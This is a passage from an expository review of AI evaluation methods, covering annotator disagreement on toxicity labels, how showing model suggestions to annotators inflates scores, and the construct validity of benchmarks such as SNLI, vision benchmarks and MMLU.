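Members of the same group also disagree. Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026), in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, asked LGBTQ+ people, Black people and women about posts containing slurs that some members of their own communities have reclaimed. Alpha within each group was 0.15, 0.06 and 0.21 respectively. Only 21 people took part, all recruited through networks for AI researchers, so the exact figures may not apply more widely. Still, if people with such similar backgrounds agree so little, a label from "a member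 of the community" depends a good deal on which member the evaluator asked.

Language models now do some of this labelling, which raises the question of whose views they reproduce. *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics* (Brown, Atreja and colleagues, 2025) compares 75,223 labels from three models on toxicity, offensiveness and politeness with individual people's labels. The estimated probability that a model agreed with an annotator was between 0.46 and 0.55 for every demographic group. The models tended to agree more with white annotators in some datasets and less in another. The strongest predictor of agreement by far was how much people disagreed with each other about the item, partly because a label can match at most half of an evenly split panel.

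Brown and colleagues' results suggest that the language models they tested had no large, general preference for the views of one broad group. The results don't support their stronger conclusion that under-representing particular groups is not a substantial concern when language models do the labelling. The study reduced race to white and non-white, and averaged over comments about many different subjects. In Suvarna and colleagues' study, insiders and outsiders disagreed in opposite directions depending on the target, and such differences can cancel out in an average.

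### What the instructions ask for

Evaluators have more control over the instructions than over annotators' beliefs. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, distinguish two kinds of labelling. Descriptive labelling asks for annotators' own views, as a survey would. Prescriptive labelling asks them to apply one standard that someone has written down. To show the difference, they randomly assigned 60 annotators to three sets of instructions for the same 200 Twitter posts:

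| Instructions | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Apply the criteria for hate speech, with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Apply the criteria for hate speech, with a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

Detailed guidelines greatly reduced disagreement between annotators, but a short definition did not. Annotators who had only the definition disagreed about much the same posts as those giving their personal opinion, which suggests that they fell back on their own views. The kappa of 0.78 shows that people can apply the detailed guidelines consistently, but not that the guidelines define hate speech well, since 20 people applying a bad definition could agree just as often.

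Even for a simple rule, labels can depend on how the evaluator asks the question. *Judging facts, judging norms* (Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues, 2023) tested this with four invented codes, including a dress code and a policy on dogs in apartment buildings. Each code banned three features, such as a dog being large. Some annotators saw the code and said whether an item broke it. Others never saw the code and said only whether each feature was present, and the researchers counted an item as a violation if any feature was. Logically the two methods should give the same answer, but they produced different labels.

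Balagopalan and colleagues found more violations under all four codes when they asked annotators about an item's features than when they asked directly whether the item broke the code. Each code had 2,000 items, with 20 annotators per item in each condition. The average gap was under 8 percentage points for clothing and online comments, and 15 to 20 for school meals and dogs. Telling one set of annotators what the labels were for did not remove the gap. The researchers suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt when their answer amounts to an accusation.

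Models trained on the feature labels were also more severe, raising more false alarms when tested against people's direct judgements of violation. Training on these labels reduced accuracy about as much as randomly corrupting 20% to 40% of the training labels. If the researchers had also taken their test labels from the feature questions, they would have mistaken the extra severity for accuracy.

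### Keeping disagreement or settling it

Some researchers argue that evaluators should stop reducing annotators' answers to one label. *The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah and colleagues, 2026) makes this case from a review of 346 papers, arguing that disagreement often reflects real ambiguity or real differences in experience, and that most labelling procedures treat it as noise. Statistical methods that estimate each annotator's reliability can make this worse, because they typically infer reliability from how often a person's labels match other people's. Someone who correctly spots an insult that the rest miss therefore looks unreliable. Evaluators can instead record the share of annotators who chose each label, or train models to predict how different annotators or groups would answer.

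The opposing argument is that many decisions require one standard. A social media company has to leave a post up or take it down, and its users can reasonably expect the same rule to apply to everyone. Röttger and colleagues, who don't consider either kind of labelling better in general, point out that written guidelines also make the standard visible. People can then read it and object to it, which they couldn't do if it rested on annotators' unstated beliefs. Under this approach, disagreement is a sign that somebody misapplied the guidelines or that the guidelines need rewriting.

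Some disagreement disappears when annotators review their answers. In *ToxiREX* (2026), annotators answering questions about toxic comments at first gave identical answers for between 34% and 82% of comments, depending on the question. They then reviewed the cases where they differed. Once they had corrected mistakes and set aside cases where they considered both answers right, agreement was at least 72% on every question. Most of the remaining disagreement came from different readings of the comment, which the annotators accepted as valid. An evaluator who treated the original answers as a record of people's beliefs would have included many slips and confusions between badly separated categories.

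Researchers who keep the spread of answers still have to choose whose answers to collect. A reliable distribution for one comment takes dozens or hundreds of people from the population of interest, and Sap and colleagues' 641 participants covered just 15 posts. Prescriptive labelling costs less per item, but it leaves the decision to whoever writes the guidelines, who may be no more representative than the annotators.

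The right approach depends on what the score is for. To test whether a model applies a company's policy, an evaluator needs labels from people trained on that policy, and should settle disagreements about the policy before labelling starts. To learn whether readers will find a chatbot offensive, the evaluator needs the spread of their opinions, which a majority vote would discard. The worst option, which seems to be common, is to give annotators a vague question and then treat the majority's guess as a standard. Wang, Caines and Hutchings (2025), in *Web(er) of Hate*, found that 23 of 135 hate speech datasets came with no definition of hate speech.

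### How the score changes

Scoring a model against the majority verdict instead of individual ratings can raise its accuracy without improving the model. The model in *Venire* predicted individual annotators' ratings with 82% accuracy. When it predicted all five ratings and took a vote, it matched the majority verdict 86% of the time. But majority verdicts are easier to guess. On the whole collection, a program that called everything harmless would match 71% of the individual ratings and 79% of the majority verdicts. The model's advantage over that baseline was 11 points on individual ratings and 7 points on majority verdicts.

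A classifier that gives one answer per comment can't match all the annotators when they disagree. In the voting example, the best possible answer, "harmless", matches only 66% of annotators on average, yet it counts as fully correct whenever the panel votes "harmless". *How Accurate Does It Feel?* (2023) describes disagreement deconvolution, a method that scores a classifier against each annotator's stable opinion instead of the majority's. The resulting score is closer to how often a user would think the classifier was right.

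The choice of annotators matters as well. Suvarna and colleagues tested Perspective API and OpenAI's moderation tool against insiders' labels and found them 58.6% and 63.6% accurate. About 40% of the posts were toxic, so a tool that flagged nothing would have scored around 60%. They also trained one language model three times, on different people's labels, and tested each version against insiders' labels. It was 72.3% accurate after training on outsiders' labels, 74.9% on everyone's and 75.2% on insiders'. The last two results differ by about two of the 669 test posts, so there is no real evidence that training on insiders' labels works better than training on everyone's.

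Rankings of models sometimes stay the same even when the labels behind them change. In *Whose Gold?* (2026), replacing one pool of annotators with another reversed the choice between chatbots' answers on 29.8% of the items but left the ranking of six models unchanged. With ten models, a similar change had an 86% chance of altering the ranking. In *PhyGround* (2026), a test of whether video generators obey physics, using the median rating of each video instead of the average did not change the rank of any of the eight models. By contrast, in one comparison in *STABLEVAL* (2026), combining annotators' labels in a different way changed scores by up to 0.148 and altered the ranks of five of the six systems.

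Whether a different way of combining labels changes the ranking depends largely on how far apart the models' scores are. In the physics test, switching to the median moved scores by at most about 0.02 on a five-point scale, less than the gap between any two neighbouring models. When more models share the same range of scores, the gaps shrink and a smaller shift is enough to reorder them. Evaluators who have kept the individual labels, and not only the majority labels, can check this in minutes by recomputing the ranking with another voting rule or with half of the annotators left out.

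## Labels given after seeing a machine's suggestion

Labelling by hand is slow, so many evaluators have a program label the items first and ask annotators to accept or correct the result. This practice, called pre-annotation, is older than language models. A 1993 paper on the Penn Treebank, a collection of sentences with grammatical labels, reported that correcting a program's labels was faster than labelling from scratch and produced more consistent, higher-quality results. But if evaluators then use the corrected labels to test the same program, they are partly comparing the program's output with itself.

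### How a suggestion raises the score

Suppose that annotators working alone would give the same label as the model on a share *g* of the items. The evaluator now shows them the model's label. With probability *a* they adopt it without further thought, and otherwise they label the item as they would have done alone. The measured agreement is then

*a* + (1 − *a*)*g*.

If *g* is 60% and *a* is one half, agreement rises to 80%, although the model has not changed. Rearranging gives *a* = (measured agreement − *g*) / (1 − *g*), the share of the original disagreements that disappear.

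A majority vote can increase the influence of a model's suggestion. Suppose each of five annotators, working alone, has a 40% chance of giving an item the model's label. The majority gives it that label 32% of the time. If each annotator sees the suggestion, adopts it half the time and otherwise judges as before, each one's chance of giving that label rises to 70% and the majority's rises to 84%. Seeing the same suggestion also raises the annotators' agreement coefficient, even if the suggestion is wrong.

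### An experiment with conversation themes

The clearest measurement of the effect comes from *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025), an experiment with 410 annotators. The main material was 200 quotes from small-group conversations in New York about COVID-19 and vaccination. Annotators decided which of 20 themes each quote contained, such as distrust of the vaccine or the influence of family and friends. Five people labelled each quote, and a theme counted if at least three chose it.

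A control group saw only the quotes. Three other groups also saw themes suggested by the language model GPT-4. One saw the suggestions as a line of text under the quote, one saw the same line with a note that the suggestions came from AI, and one saw the suggested answers already highlighted on the form. All three could reject any suggestion.

The table gives the average share of GPT-4's suggested themes that the annotators also chose:

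| Annotators who had to choose the theme | Control group | Groups that saw suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 of 5 | 40% | 81–87% |
| At least 4 of 5 | 24% | 56–65% |
| All 5 | 8% | 28–38% |

The rise in the first row is what the formula above would give if the panels had adopted 68% to 78% of the suggestions without examining them. Annotators adopted most of the suggestions even when told that they came from AI. Highlighting the answers in advance produced the most unanimous panels.

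The suggestions had a similar effect on GPT-4's F1 score, a common metric for rare labels. F1 combines precision, *P*, with the true positive rate, *T*, as 2*PT* / (*P* + *T*), so it is high only if both are high. For example, if a model assigns a theme to 10 quotes, annotators assign it to 6, and 4 quotes are in both sets, precision is 40%, the true positive rate is 67% and F1 is 0.5. Averaged over the 20 themes, GPT-4 scored 0.47 against the control group's labels and 0.79 against the labels from people who had seen its suggestions as text. Llama 3.1, another language model, scored 0.44 against the control group's labels and 0.79 against the labels from people who had seen its own suggestions.

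The suggestions also changed the apparent frequency of themes in the conversations. The control group found four quotes in which someone mentioned basing a decision about vaccination on data. Annotators who saw GPT-4's suggestions as text found 19, which moved the theme from the rarest of three personal motives to a tie for second place. Someone planning a vaccination campaign might well give different advice depending on which set of labels they used.

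Annotators did not work faster with suggestions. They averaged 54 seconds a quote in the control group and between 66 and 79 seconds with GPT-4's help. Those who saw suggestions also had to rate them, which may explain the extra time, so the experiment doesn't show that suggestions slow people down. Annotators with suggestions felt more confident and thought they understood the task better, but they did no better on check questions that nearly everyone in an earlier test had answered the same way.

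### Whether the suggestions improved the labels

The 19 quotes may be closer to the truth than the four. A person checking 20 themes will miss some, and a suggestion can prompt them to look again. For example, someone might overlook a passing remark about a medical study, then see the theme suggested and rightly agree. The control group's labels are also a doubtful standard, because annotators in a preliminary test often disagreed about the themes.

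Schroeder and colleagues can't tell whether annotators used the suggestions as reminders or simply deferred to them, since nobody knows the correct themes. One way to find out would be to show the 15 or more additional quotes to experts who did not know where the labels came from. Another would be to plant clearly wrong suggestions, which annotators would reject if they were using suggestions only as reminders.

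Berzak, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations*, had people judge labels without knowing their source. The task was parsing, which means marking which word each word in a sentence depends on and how. Five trained students worked on 360 sentences written by learners of English. For each sentence, one student wrote labels from scratch and another corrected them. Two others each corrected the output of a different parsing program, Turbo or RBG. This produced three answer keys, and the researchers scored both parsers on all of them by the share of words for which the parser got both the link and its type right:

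| Answer key | Turbo's score | RBG's score |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected from a student's labels | 82.3% | 82.1% |
| Corrected from Turbo's output | 89.2% | 84.9% |
| Corrected from RBG's output | 84.4% | 87.9% |

The parsers tie on the students' key, but each beats the other on the key made by correcting its own output. An evaluator could therefore choose the winner by choosing which parser's output to correct. Turbo made 39% fewer errors on its own key than on the students' key, and RBG made 32% fewer. Those shares are about half as large as in the experiment with conversation themes, perhaps because the students had months of training and detailed rules to follow.

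Where the keys differed, the fifth student ranked the alternatives without knowing their source. These judges preferred the key made from a student's labels to the one made from Turbo's output in 62% to 64% of cases, depending on the type of label. They preferred it to the one made from RBG's output in 57% to 61%. So in this experiment the suggestions made the labels worse. The result isn't decisive, because the judges had trained alongside the annotators and may have shared their habits. The students' key could also have been affected by anchoring, since whoever corrected it had seen another student's labels.

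Suggestions can also help, even when they mislead some people. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with a program's estimate in view. The experts' estimates improved overall, but in about 7% of cases wrong advice led an expert to abandon a correct assessment.

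One standard measure of how much people rely on such advice is

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate).

An expert who first says 30%, sees advice of 50% and settles on 40% has given the advice a weight of one half. In a related statistical model, Rosbach and colleagues found that the program's estimate influenced the final answer almost as much as the expert's own first estimate. The program's influence grew when the experts were short of time, and more experienced experts relied on it less. Rosbach and colleagues call this anchoring, but a weight of about one half isn't necessarily an error, since averaging two independent and equally good estimates reduces random error.

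More accurate labels, however, don't guarantee a fairer evaluation score. Suppose a model answers 800 of 1,000 yes-or-no questions correctly. Annotators working alone make 150 mistakes, spread evenly over the questions. After seeing the model's answers, they make only 100 mistakes, but 80 of these are wrong answers taken from the model. A rival model also answers 800 questions correctly, and its mistakes are independent of the first model's.

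| Labels used as the answer key | Wrong labels | Score of the model that made the suggestions | Rival's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators alone | 150 | 71% | 71% |
| Annotators who saw the suggestions | 100 | 86% | 74% |

The two models are equally good. They tie when scored against the annotators' own labels, although both scores are too low. The pre-annotated labels contain a third fewer mistakes, but scoring against them puts one model 12 points ahead. The pre-annotated labels might be better for training a new model, but they would be a poor choice for comparing these two.

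### Correcting too little and too much

When a task has known answers, researchers can see which wrong suggestions annotators accept. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 people in the United States check greenhouse gas figures taken from company reports. Each screen showed a table of emissions and a statement such as "The 2020 Scope 3 emissions are 533, according to the AI", which participants had to judge correct or incorrect. The researchers wrote the statements so that they could control the errors. Everyone checked ten tables. Only the last seven counted towards the results, and four of those had a wrong suggestion.

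Undercorrection is the share of wrong suggestions that an annotator accepts, and overcorrection is the share of correct suggestions that an annotator rejects. When such labels are used to score a model, undercorrection turns its errors into correct answers and overcorrection does the reverse. If a share *c* of the model's suggestions is correct, its measured accuracy will be

*c*(1 − overcorrection) + (1 − *c*) × undercorrection.

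Half the participants had to type in the right value whenever they rejected a suggestion. This extra work made people reject fewer suggestions, as the researchers had predicted, so undercorrection rose and overcorrection fell.

The paper's summary emphasises that requiring a correction reduced engagement and led people to accept more wrong suggestions. But participants who had to supply a correction judged 68% of the suggestions correctly, compared with 66% for those who did not, and there was no difference in accuracy in a regression that controlled for other factors. The requirement made people more reluctant to reject any suggestion, but there is no sign that it made their judgements worse overall.

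Requiring annotators to correct the suggestions they reject could distort an evaluation even if it made their judgements more accurate overall. Suppose a model is 80% accurate, and annotators reject 10% of its correct suggestions and accept 35% of its wrong ones. They judge 85% of its suggestions correctly, and its measured accuracy is 79%, which is nearly right because the two kinds of mistake almost cancel out. If the requirement changes the rates to 5% and 40%, they will judge 88% of the suggestions correctly, but the model's measured accuracy will rise to 84%. Beck and colleagues suggest having different people judge the suggestions and correct them, so that nobody can save effort by accepting a suggestion.

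Participants' attitudes to AI mattered more than their demographic traits. Those who were more sceptical of AI and automation accepted fewer wrong suggestions and were more accurate overall, although they also rejected more correct ones. But only 1,230 of the participants, or 44%, had completed the survey of attitudes, and the researchers could not assign attitudes at random. Sceptics also had an advantage because most of the suggestions were wrong. Someone who rejected all seven would have been right 57% of the time, and someone who accepted them all 43%. If nine suggestions in ten had been correct, a habit of rejecting them would have caused far more errors, so the result is not a good reason to hire only people who distrust AI.

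Two other changes made no clear difference. Participants who saw three wrong suggestions at the start did about as well afterwards as those who saw three correct ones. This shows that early mistakes had no lasting effect on how people treated the program's suggestions, though each suggestion may still have influenced the answer on its own screen. Offering a bonus of £0.75 to the most accurate tenth did not improve accuracy either. The bonus was large relative to the basic pay of £1.95, but most people had no realistic chance of winning it.

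Participants caught 82% of the suggestions with a wrong digit and about 77% of those with a figure from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of those that broke one of the rules defining a valid figure, even though every screen showed those rules. Human checking may therefore remove a model's obvious errors from the answer key but leave errors about what counts as a valid figure.

The experiment had no group that worked without suggestions, so it can't show how many of these mistakes people would have made anyway, for example because they didn't understand the rules.

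### When the pull is weak

Some suggestions hardly change people's answers. Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026), in *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, relabelled four well-known collections of photographs used to test programs that find objects. At least 11 annotators saw each object in a box, together with a proposed class such as "car", and could confirm the class or choose another. To check the effect of the proposal, the researchers had annotators label samples of about 1,000 objects with no class proposed. The table shows how often annotators chose the class that the main procedure proposed:

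| Objects | No class proposed | Class proposed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen objects in COCO | 73.4% | 90.2% | +16.8 points |
| Pascal VOC (everyday objects) | 84.5% | 91.5% | +7.0 points |
| Cityscapes (street scenes) | 82.7% | 88.8% | +6.1 points |
| People in COCO | 88.3% | 87.6% | −0.7 points |
| KITTI (street scenes) | 88.6% | 86.8% | −1.8 points |

The researchers attribute the differences to how ambiguous the objects look. That fits the contrast between kitchen objects and people, since a cup is easier to mistake for a bowl than a person is for anything else on the list. It fits less well with the different results from the two collections of street scenes, which contain similar objects.

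The proposed class came from another person who had marked the object earlier, so the study shows that a suggestion can sway people even when no machine is involved. The comparison also changed the order of the objects. Annotators who saw no proposal were shown all classes in mixed order, which kept them from settling into a rhythm of confirming one class after another. That rhythm may explain part of the gap.

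*The Human Factor in Data Cleaning* (AbdElazim, Islam and Milani, 2026) reports that people followed an expert more readily than a program, but the comparison is weak. Fifty-one people, mostly in technical jobs, looked for suspicious entries in small tables of census-style records. They first decided alone, then saw which records an expert had flagged. Of the 46 who changed a decision, 31 moved towards the expert. The study had no group that reconsidered its answers without seeing flags, so it is hard to say how much of this movement the expert caused.

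In another task, participants filled in the missing education level of a 35-year-old teacher. A program then recommended "high school", and only five of the 51 switched to that answer. The recommendation was implausible for a teacher, so their refusal may only show that people reject advice they can easily recognise as bad. The two tasks differed in both the source and the quality of the advice, so the experiment can't separate the effects of the two.

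*Divide, Cache, Conquer* (2025) reports a small effect in a task much closer to ordinary pre-annotation. Two annotators checked a language model's sentiment and emotion labels for 40 short texts, and agreed with the model 70% to 80% of the time. When they labelled without seeing the model's answers, agreement fell only slightly, but the work took about 50% longer. The researchers showed the model's labels again for the next 160 texts. A test with two annotators and 40 texts could easily have missed a moderate effect.

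Together, these results suggest that a machine's proposed label influences annotators most when the label is plausible and they are unsure. Evaluators also most need an independent opinion on those items.

### Remedies and what they cost

The most direct remedy is to have annotators label each item before they see the suggestion, and to keep both answers. The evaluator can then score the model against the first answers and use the suggestions to catch slips. In *WhoSaidIt*, Gao, Monroe and colleagues (2026) used a version of this method at the language-learning company Duolingo, citing the results of Schroeder and colleagues. Their annotators decided what short sentences in 11 languages revealed about the speaker, for example that the speaker was an adult or a vegetarian. A senior expert then reviewed selected cases in which a model disagreed, and kept the original label unless there was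 clear evidence against it. A model could still have influenced the labels, because the researchers had used one to help draft the labelling rules.

Having annotators label items before they see the model's suggestions loses the time that pre-annotation was supposed to save. If they then review only their disagreements with the model, the review can bring back the bias towards the model's answers. If annotators agree with a model on 60% of items and then accept its answer on half of the rest, agreement rises to 80%, the same as when they saw the suggestions from the start. The review also misses items on which the annotators and the model made the same mistake. *DyMT-ESB* (2026), a test of social bias in conversations with chatbots, used this kind of review to find ambiguous cases. It warns that the result is not an independent measure of agreement, and relies on the labels that annotators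 gave before seeing the model's. An evaluator who also wants to correct the labels can have people review a random sample of the agreements as well as the disagreements.

Another idea, which Schroeder and colleagues propose but did not test, is to show annotators several possible answers, or the model's confidence in its answer, so that no single suggestion dominates. The annotators who labelled kitchen objects could choose any class and still favoured the proposed one, so making other answers available is not enough. Showing the output of two different models may work better, because annotators can look more closely where the models disagree. In the parsing experiment, when a student had approved a label that only one parser gave, the judges preferred the competing label from the students' key 74% to 85% of the time. When both parsers had given the approved label, the judges were much closer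 to evenly split, at 52% to 58%.

Taking suggestions from a model that is not being tested avoids the most obvious favouritism, but different models often make the same mistakes. Each parser in that experiment scored two to three points higher on the key made from its rival's output than on the students' key. Llama's themes matched GPT-4's with an average F1 of 0.62, while neither model scored above 0.47 against people working alone. Suggestions from one language model could therefore raise the scores of language models in general.

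The safeguard that takes the least work is to have other annotators label a random sample without suggestions. Penquitt and colleagues found that labelling without a proposed class took about twice as long. At that rate, relabelling a tenth of the items adds 20% to the work, while labelling everything without suggestions doubles it. The sample shows how much the suggestions changed the labels. It can also be used for a statistical correction, which removed more than half of the gap for kitchen objects and for Pascal VOC.

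A small sample of unassisted labels gives only a rough estimate. If 60 of 100 match the model's, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate of agreement runs from 50% to 69%. A sample of that size can reveal a jump to 80% when labellers see the model's suggestions, but not a rise of five points, and the gap between two competing models is often smaller than that. To rank models that close, the evaluator needs either a much larger unassisted sample or a test set that people labelled without seeing any model's answers.

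## Whether a benchmark measures what its name says

Accurate labels make a benchmark score a reliable count of right answers, but they don't establish which ability the score measures. A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with an answer key and a scoring rule, which people use to compare models. Most benchmarks are presented as tests of an ability, such as reasoning or image understanding. A benchmark's construct validity is the degree to which it measures that ability. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) traces the idea to the psychologists Cronbach and Meehl, who in 1955 applied it to qualities that nobody can measure directly.

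### From a score to an ability

Suppose a model scores 85% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and someone concludes that it can reason. That conclusion depends on five steps, and the people who built the test used their judgement in each.

The benchmark's designers defined the ability as reasoning through several steps of mathematics. They tested it with word problems, which also require reading comprehension and arithmetic, so a model that reasons well but multiplies badly will lose marks. They then collected a sample of problems. If they had copied an exam that bans calculators, the numbers would all have been easy, and the score would have been little guide to performance on harder sums. Their scoring rule compares only the final answer with the key, so a model can make a mistake in its working and still get the mark if its answer happens to be right. The last step is to generalise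 from these problems to others, but models do markedly worse on newly written problems of the same kind, probably because they met some of the originals in training.

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) uses GSM8K as a worked example. It concludes that the benchmark is generally valid as a test of school mathematics, but that claims about logical reasoning need more support.

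### A review of 445 benchmarks

Bean and colleagues examined how well benchmark builders justify these steps. They started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences and kept the 2,189 whose titles or abstracts mentioned both benchmarks and language models. A language model narrowed these to 522, and 29 expert reviewers chose 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one. One reviewer answered a standard set of questions about each paper, and a second sorted the answers into categories.

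| Step | What the papers did | What the reviewers recommend |
|---|---|---|
| Define the ability | 78.2% gave a definition, but 47.8% of those definitions are contested | Define it precisely |
| Choose tasks | Under 10% used complete real-world tasks | Measure that ability and nothing else |
| Sample items | 12.3% used only data that was easy to get, and another 27.0% used some | Sample representatively, admit the limits of reused data, and check whether models have seen the items |
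| Score | 16.0% used statistical tests or gave the uncertainty of the scores | Compare models statistically and analyse their errors |
| Generalise | 53.4% gave evidence that the benchmark is valid | Justify the link between the test and the ability |

Only about 41% of the papers (the product of the two figures in the first row) gave a widely accepted definition of what they measured.

The review's figures are approximate. Two reviewers independently coded 46 of the papers, and their average agreement coefficient was 0.52, which on a yes-or-no question corresponds to giving the same answer 76% of the time. The review also counts every paper once, regardless of how many people use its benchmark, and leaves out benchmarks that companies release without publishing at a conference. It mostly records what builders wrote down, and a benchmark can work well even if nobody has defended its validity,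 although its users then have no particular reason to think it does.

### Right answers for the wrong reasons

The classic example of a test that models could pass without the ability it was meant to measure comes from natural language inference. A model is given a premise, such as "Two dogs are running through a field", and a second sentence, the hypothesis. Based on the premise, it labels the hypothesis as entailment if it must be true, neutral if it might be true, or contradiction if it must be false. To build SNLI, a large collection of these sentence pairs, researchers paid online workers to write one hypothesis of each kind for each premise they were shown.

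Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple classifier on the hypotheses alone. It chose the right label for 67% of the test items without seeing the premises, compared with 34% for always choosing the most common label. On MultiNLI, a more varied collection, it scored about 53%.

The classifier could do this because the workers had taken shortcuts. They often wrote contradictions by adding a word like "nobody" or "no", or by saying that someone was sleeping, which contradicts almost any activity. They wrote entailments by making the premise vaguer, such as turning a dog into an animal, and neutral sentences by adding a reason or a purpose, which made them longer. Some of these habits may have come from the instructions, whose example for the two dogs included "There are animals outdoors" and puppies running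 "to catch a stick". Gururangan and colleagues call such patterns annotation artefacts. They reveal the answers even if every label is correct. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) reports the same weakness in items that language models wrote.

The best of three full models that Gururangan and colleagues tested was 86.5% accurate overall, but only 72.7% accurate on the items that a classifier that never saw the premise had got wrong. They concluded that the full models rely heavily on the artefacts. That goes a little too far, because the classifier's results show only that a model could ignore the premise. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, tested whether models do ignore it. They took items that simpler models had answered correctly, probably by using the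 artefacts, and rewrote the premise so that the right answer changed. For example, the hypothesis "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert" contradicts a premise in which she walks the ox through a green field, but follows from one in which it carries her across the Sahara.

A model that used only the hypothesis would have kept its old answer and been wrong. RoBERTa averaged 73% on the 300 rewritten SNLI items, compared with 91% on the ordinary test, so it usually used the premise. But it scored only 42% when the answer had changed from neutral to entailment, which suggests that clues in the hypothesis still had some effect.

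### Answering questions about missing images

More recent models can do well on vision benchmarks without being given the images. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) gave four leading models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, questions about images and videos from six benchmarks, with the images left out. On average the models kept 70% to 80% of their usual accuracy. In a separate test, they often described the missing image in confident detail.

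Part of that 70% to 80% comes from lucky guesses. MicroVQA consists of five-option questions about microscope images, so random guessing would score 20%. GPT-5.1 was 61.5% accurate with the images and 43.8% without them, so it kept 71% of its accuracy. Counting only accuracy above 20%, it kept 57%. Gemini 3 Pro fell from 68.8% to 32.1%, keeping 25% by the same measure. The Gemini result also contradicts the paper's claim that every model scored more without the images than it gained from having them.

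The paper's strongest evidence comes from a small language model that cannot process images. Asadi and colleagues trained it on the text of questions from ReXVQA, a large chest X-ray benchmark. On held-out test questions, it beat all the leading models and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. A high score on this benchmark is therefore not enough to show that a model can read an X-ray. As with the missing premises, the result doesn't show that other models ignore the images. To test whether they do, an evaluator could copy Srikanth and Rudinger's method and swap in an X-ray that changes the correct answer.

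Asadi and colleagues tried to remove the suspect questions by discarding every question that any of three models had answered correctly without the image, which left about a quarter of each of three benchmarks. This filter also removes many sound questions, because if three models guess independently among five options, at least one of them will be right 49% of the time (1 − 0.8³). On two of the benchmarks, the filter swapped the models in second and third place, but the new gaps between them are one or two points on roughly 500 questions or fewer, which chance could easily produce.

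Answer options can also help a model in tests that involve only text. Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026), in *From Small to Large*, gave 14 models questions from medical exams with and without the options. Average accuracy fell from 82.3% to 50.9% when the models had to write the answer themselves. Memorisation doesn't seem to be the main explanation, because although the strongest models could reconstruct about a quarter of the questions from the options alone, they were still accurate on the rest. Some of the fall may come from the new format, since a question without options can have several defensible answers. Even so, doctors don't get a list of options when they see a patient, so the lower figure is probably the better guide to what a model can do unaided.

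### Whose knowledge the items test

A benchmark can be free of shortcuts and still test only part of what its name describes. MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) contains about 14,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. Its creators wrote it in English from English sources, and developers often translate it to test models in other languages. For *Global MMLU*, Singh, Romanou and colleagues (2024) had 200 annotators check 50 questions from each subject, 2,850 in all, to identify those that require knowledge of a particular culture, region or dialect.

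Global MMLU reports that 28% of a sample of questions from the MMLU benchmark require knowledge of a particular culture, region or dialect. Of the questions linked to a single culture, 86.5% concerned Western culture, and of those linked to a single region, 84.9% concerned North America or Europe. A question about American law translated into Yoruba may be a fair test of whether a model understands the language, but it is weak evidence of whether the model can answer the questions a Yoruba speaker would want to ask.

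Singh and colleagues also report that culturally sensitive questions distort rankings. In each language, they ranked 14 models on the whole sample, then separately on the culturally sensitive questions and on the others. Compared with the whole-sample ranking, the sensitive questions produced an average of 5.7 rank changes, and the others 3.4.

This comparison is weaker than the audit itself. The other questions make up 72% of the sample, so a ranking based on them is bound to resemble the overall one. The ranking on the sensitive questions is also noisier, because there are only 792 of them against 2,058 others. Science, technology and mathematics supply 45% of the other questions but only 3% of the sensitive ones, so a model that is relatively good at history would move up on the sensitive questions even if it knew nothing special about the West. A fairer comparison would use random sets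 of 792 questions with the same mix of subjects.

Better translation can't fix a benchmark's choice of questions. *Multilingual European Language Models* (2025) describes an alternative, the INCLUDE benchmark, whose builders collected questions from local exams. Such a test covers local knowledge better, but its scores are harder to compare across languages because the questions differ.

### Whether tests of one ability agree

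Psychologists check construct validity partly by comparing tests with one another. Two tests of the same ability should rank people similarly, which is called convergent validity. They should also agree more with each other than with tests of other abilities, which is called discriminant validity.

*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) applied this idea to 56 benchmarks and 53 models. Safety benchmarks that claimed to measure the same thing often ranked the models quite differently. Capability benchmarks had the opposite problem, since tests of reasoning agreed with tests of knowledge about as well as with one another. In some cases, a shared format made two benchmarks agree more than a shared subject did. Rankings by accuracy on BBQ, a test of social bias, resembled rankings on reasoning tests more than those on other bias tests. BBQ accuracy is often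 the only measure of bias that companies report for a new model.

The overlap between capabilities may come from differences in model size rather than flaws in the tests. The models with published sizes ranged from 0.5 billion to 685 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and larger models tend to be better at everything. Spelling and long jump scores would also correlate strongly among schoolchildren aged 5 to 18, because older children tend to do better at both.

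Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, tries to remove this effect. His statistical model separates three things that a score mixes together: the model's size, a few underlying capabilities, and error specific to each test. In simplified form,

capability = *w* × log(size) + a part that size does not explain,

adjusted score = the sum of (loading × capability) + error,

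where a loading is how strongly a task depends on a capability. The adjustment turns a score *s* into log[(*s* − *c*) / (1 − *s*)], where *c* is the score from guessing. It allows for the fact that scores rise slowly near the guessing level and near 100%, and faster in between.

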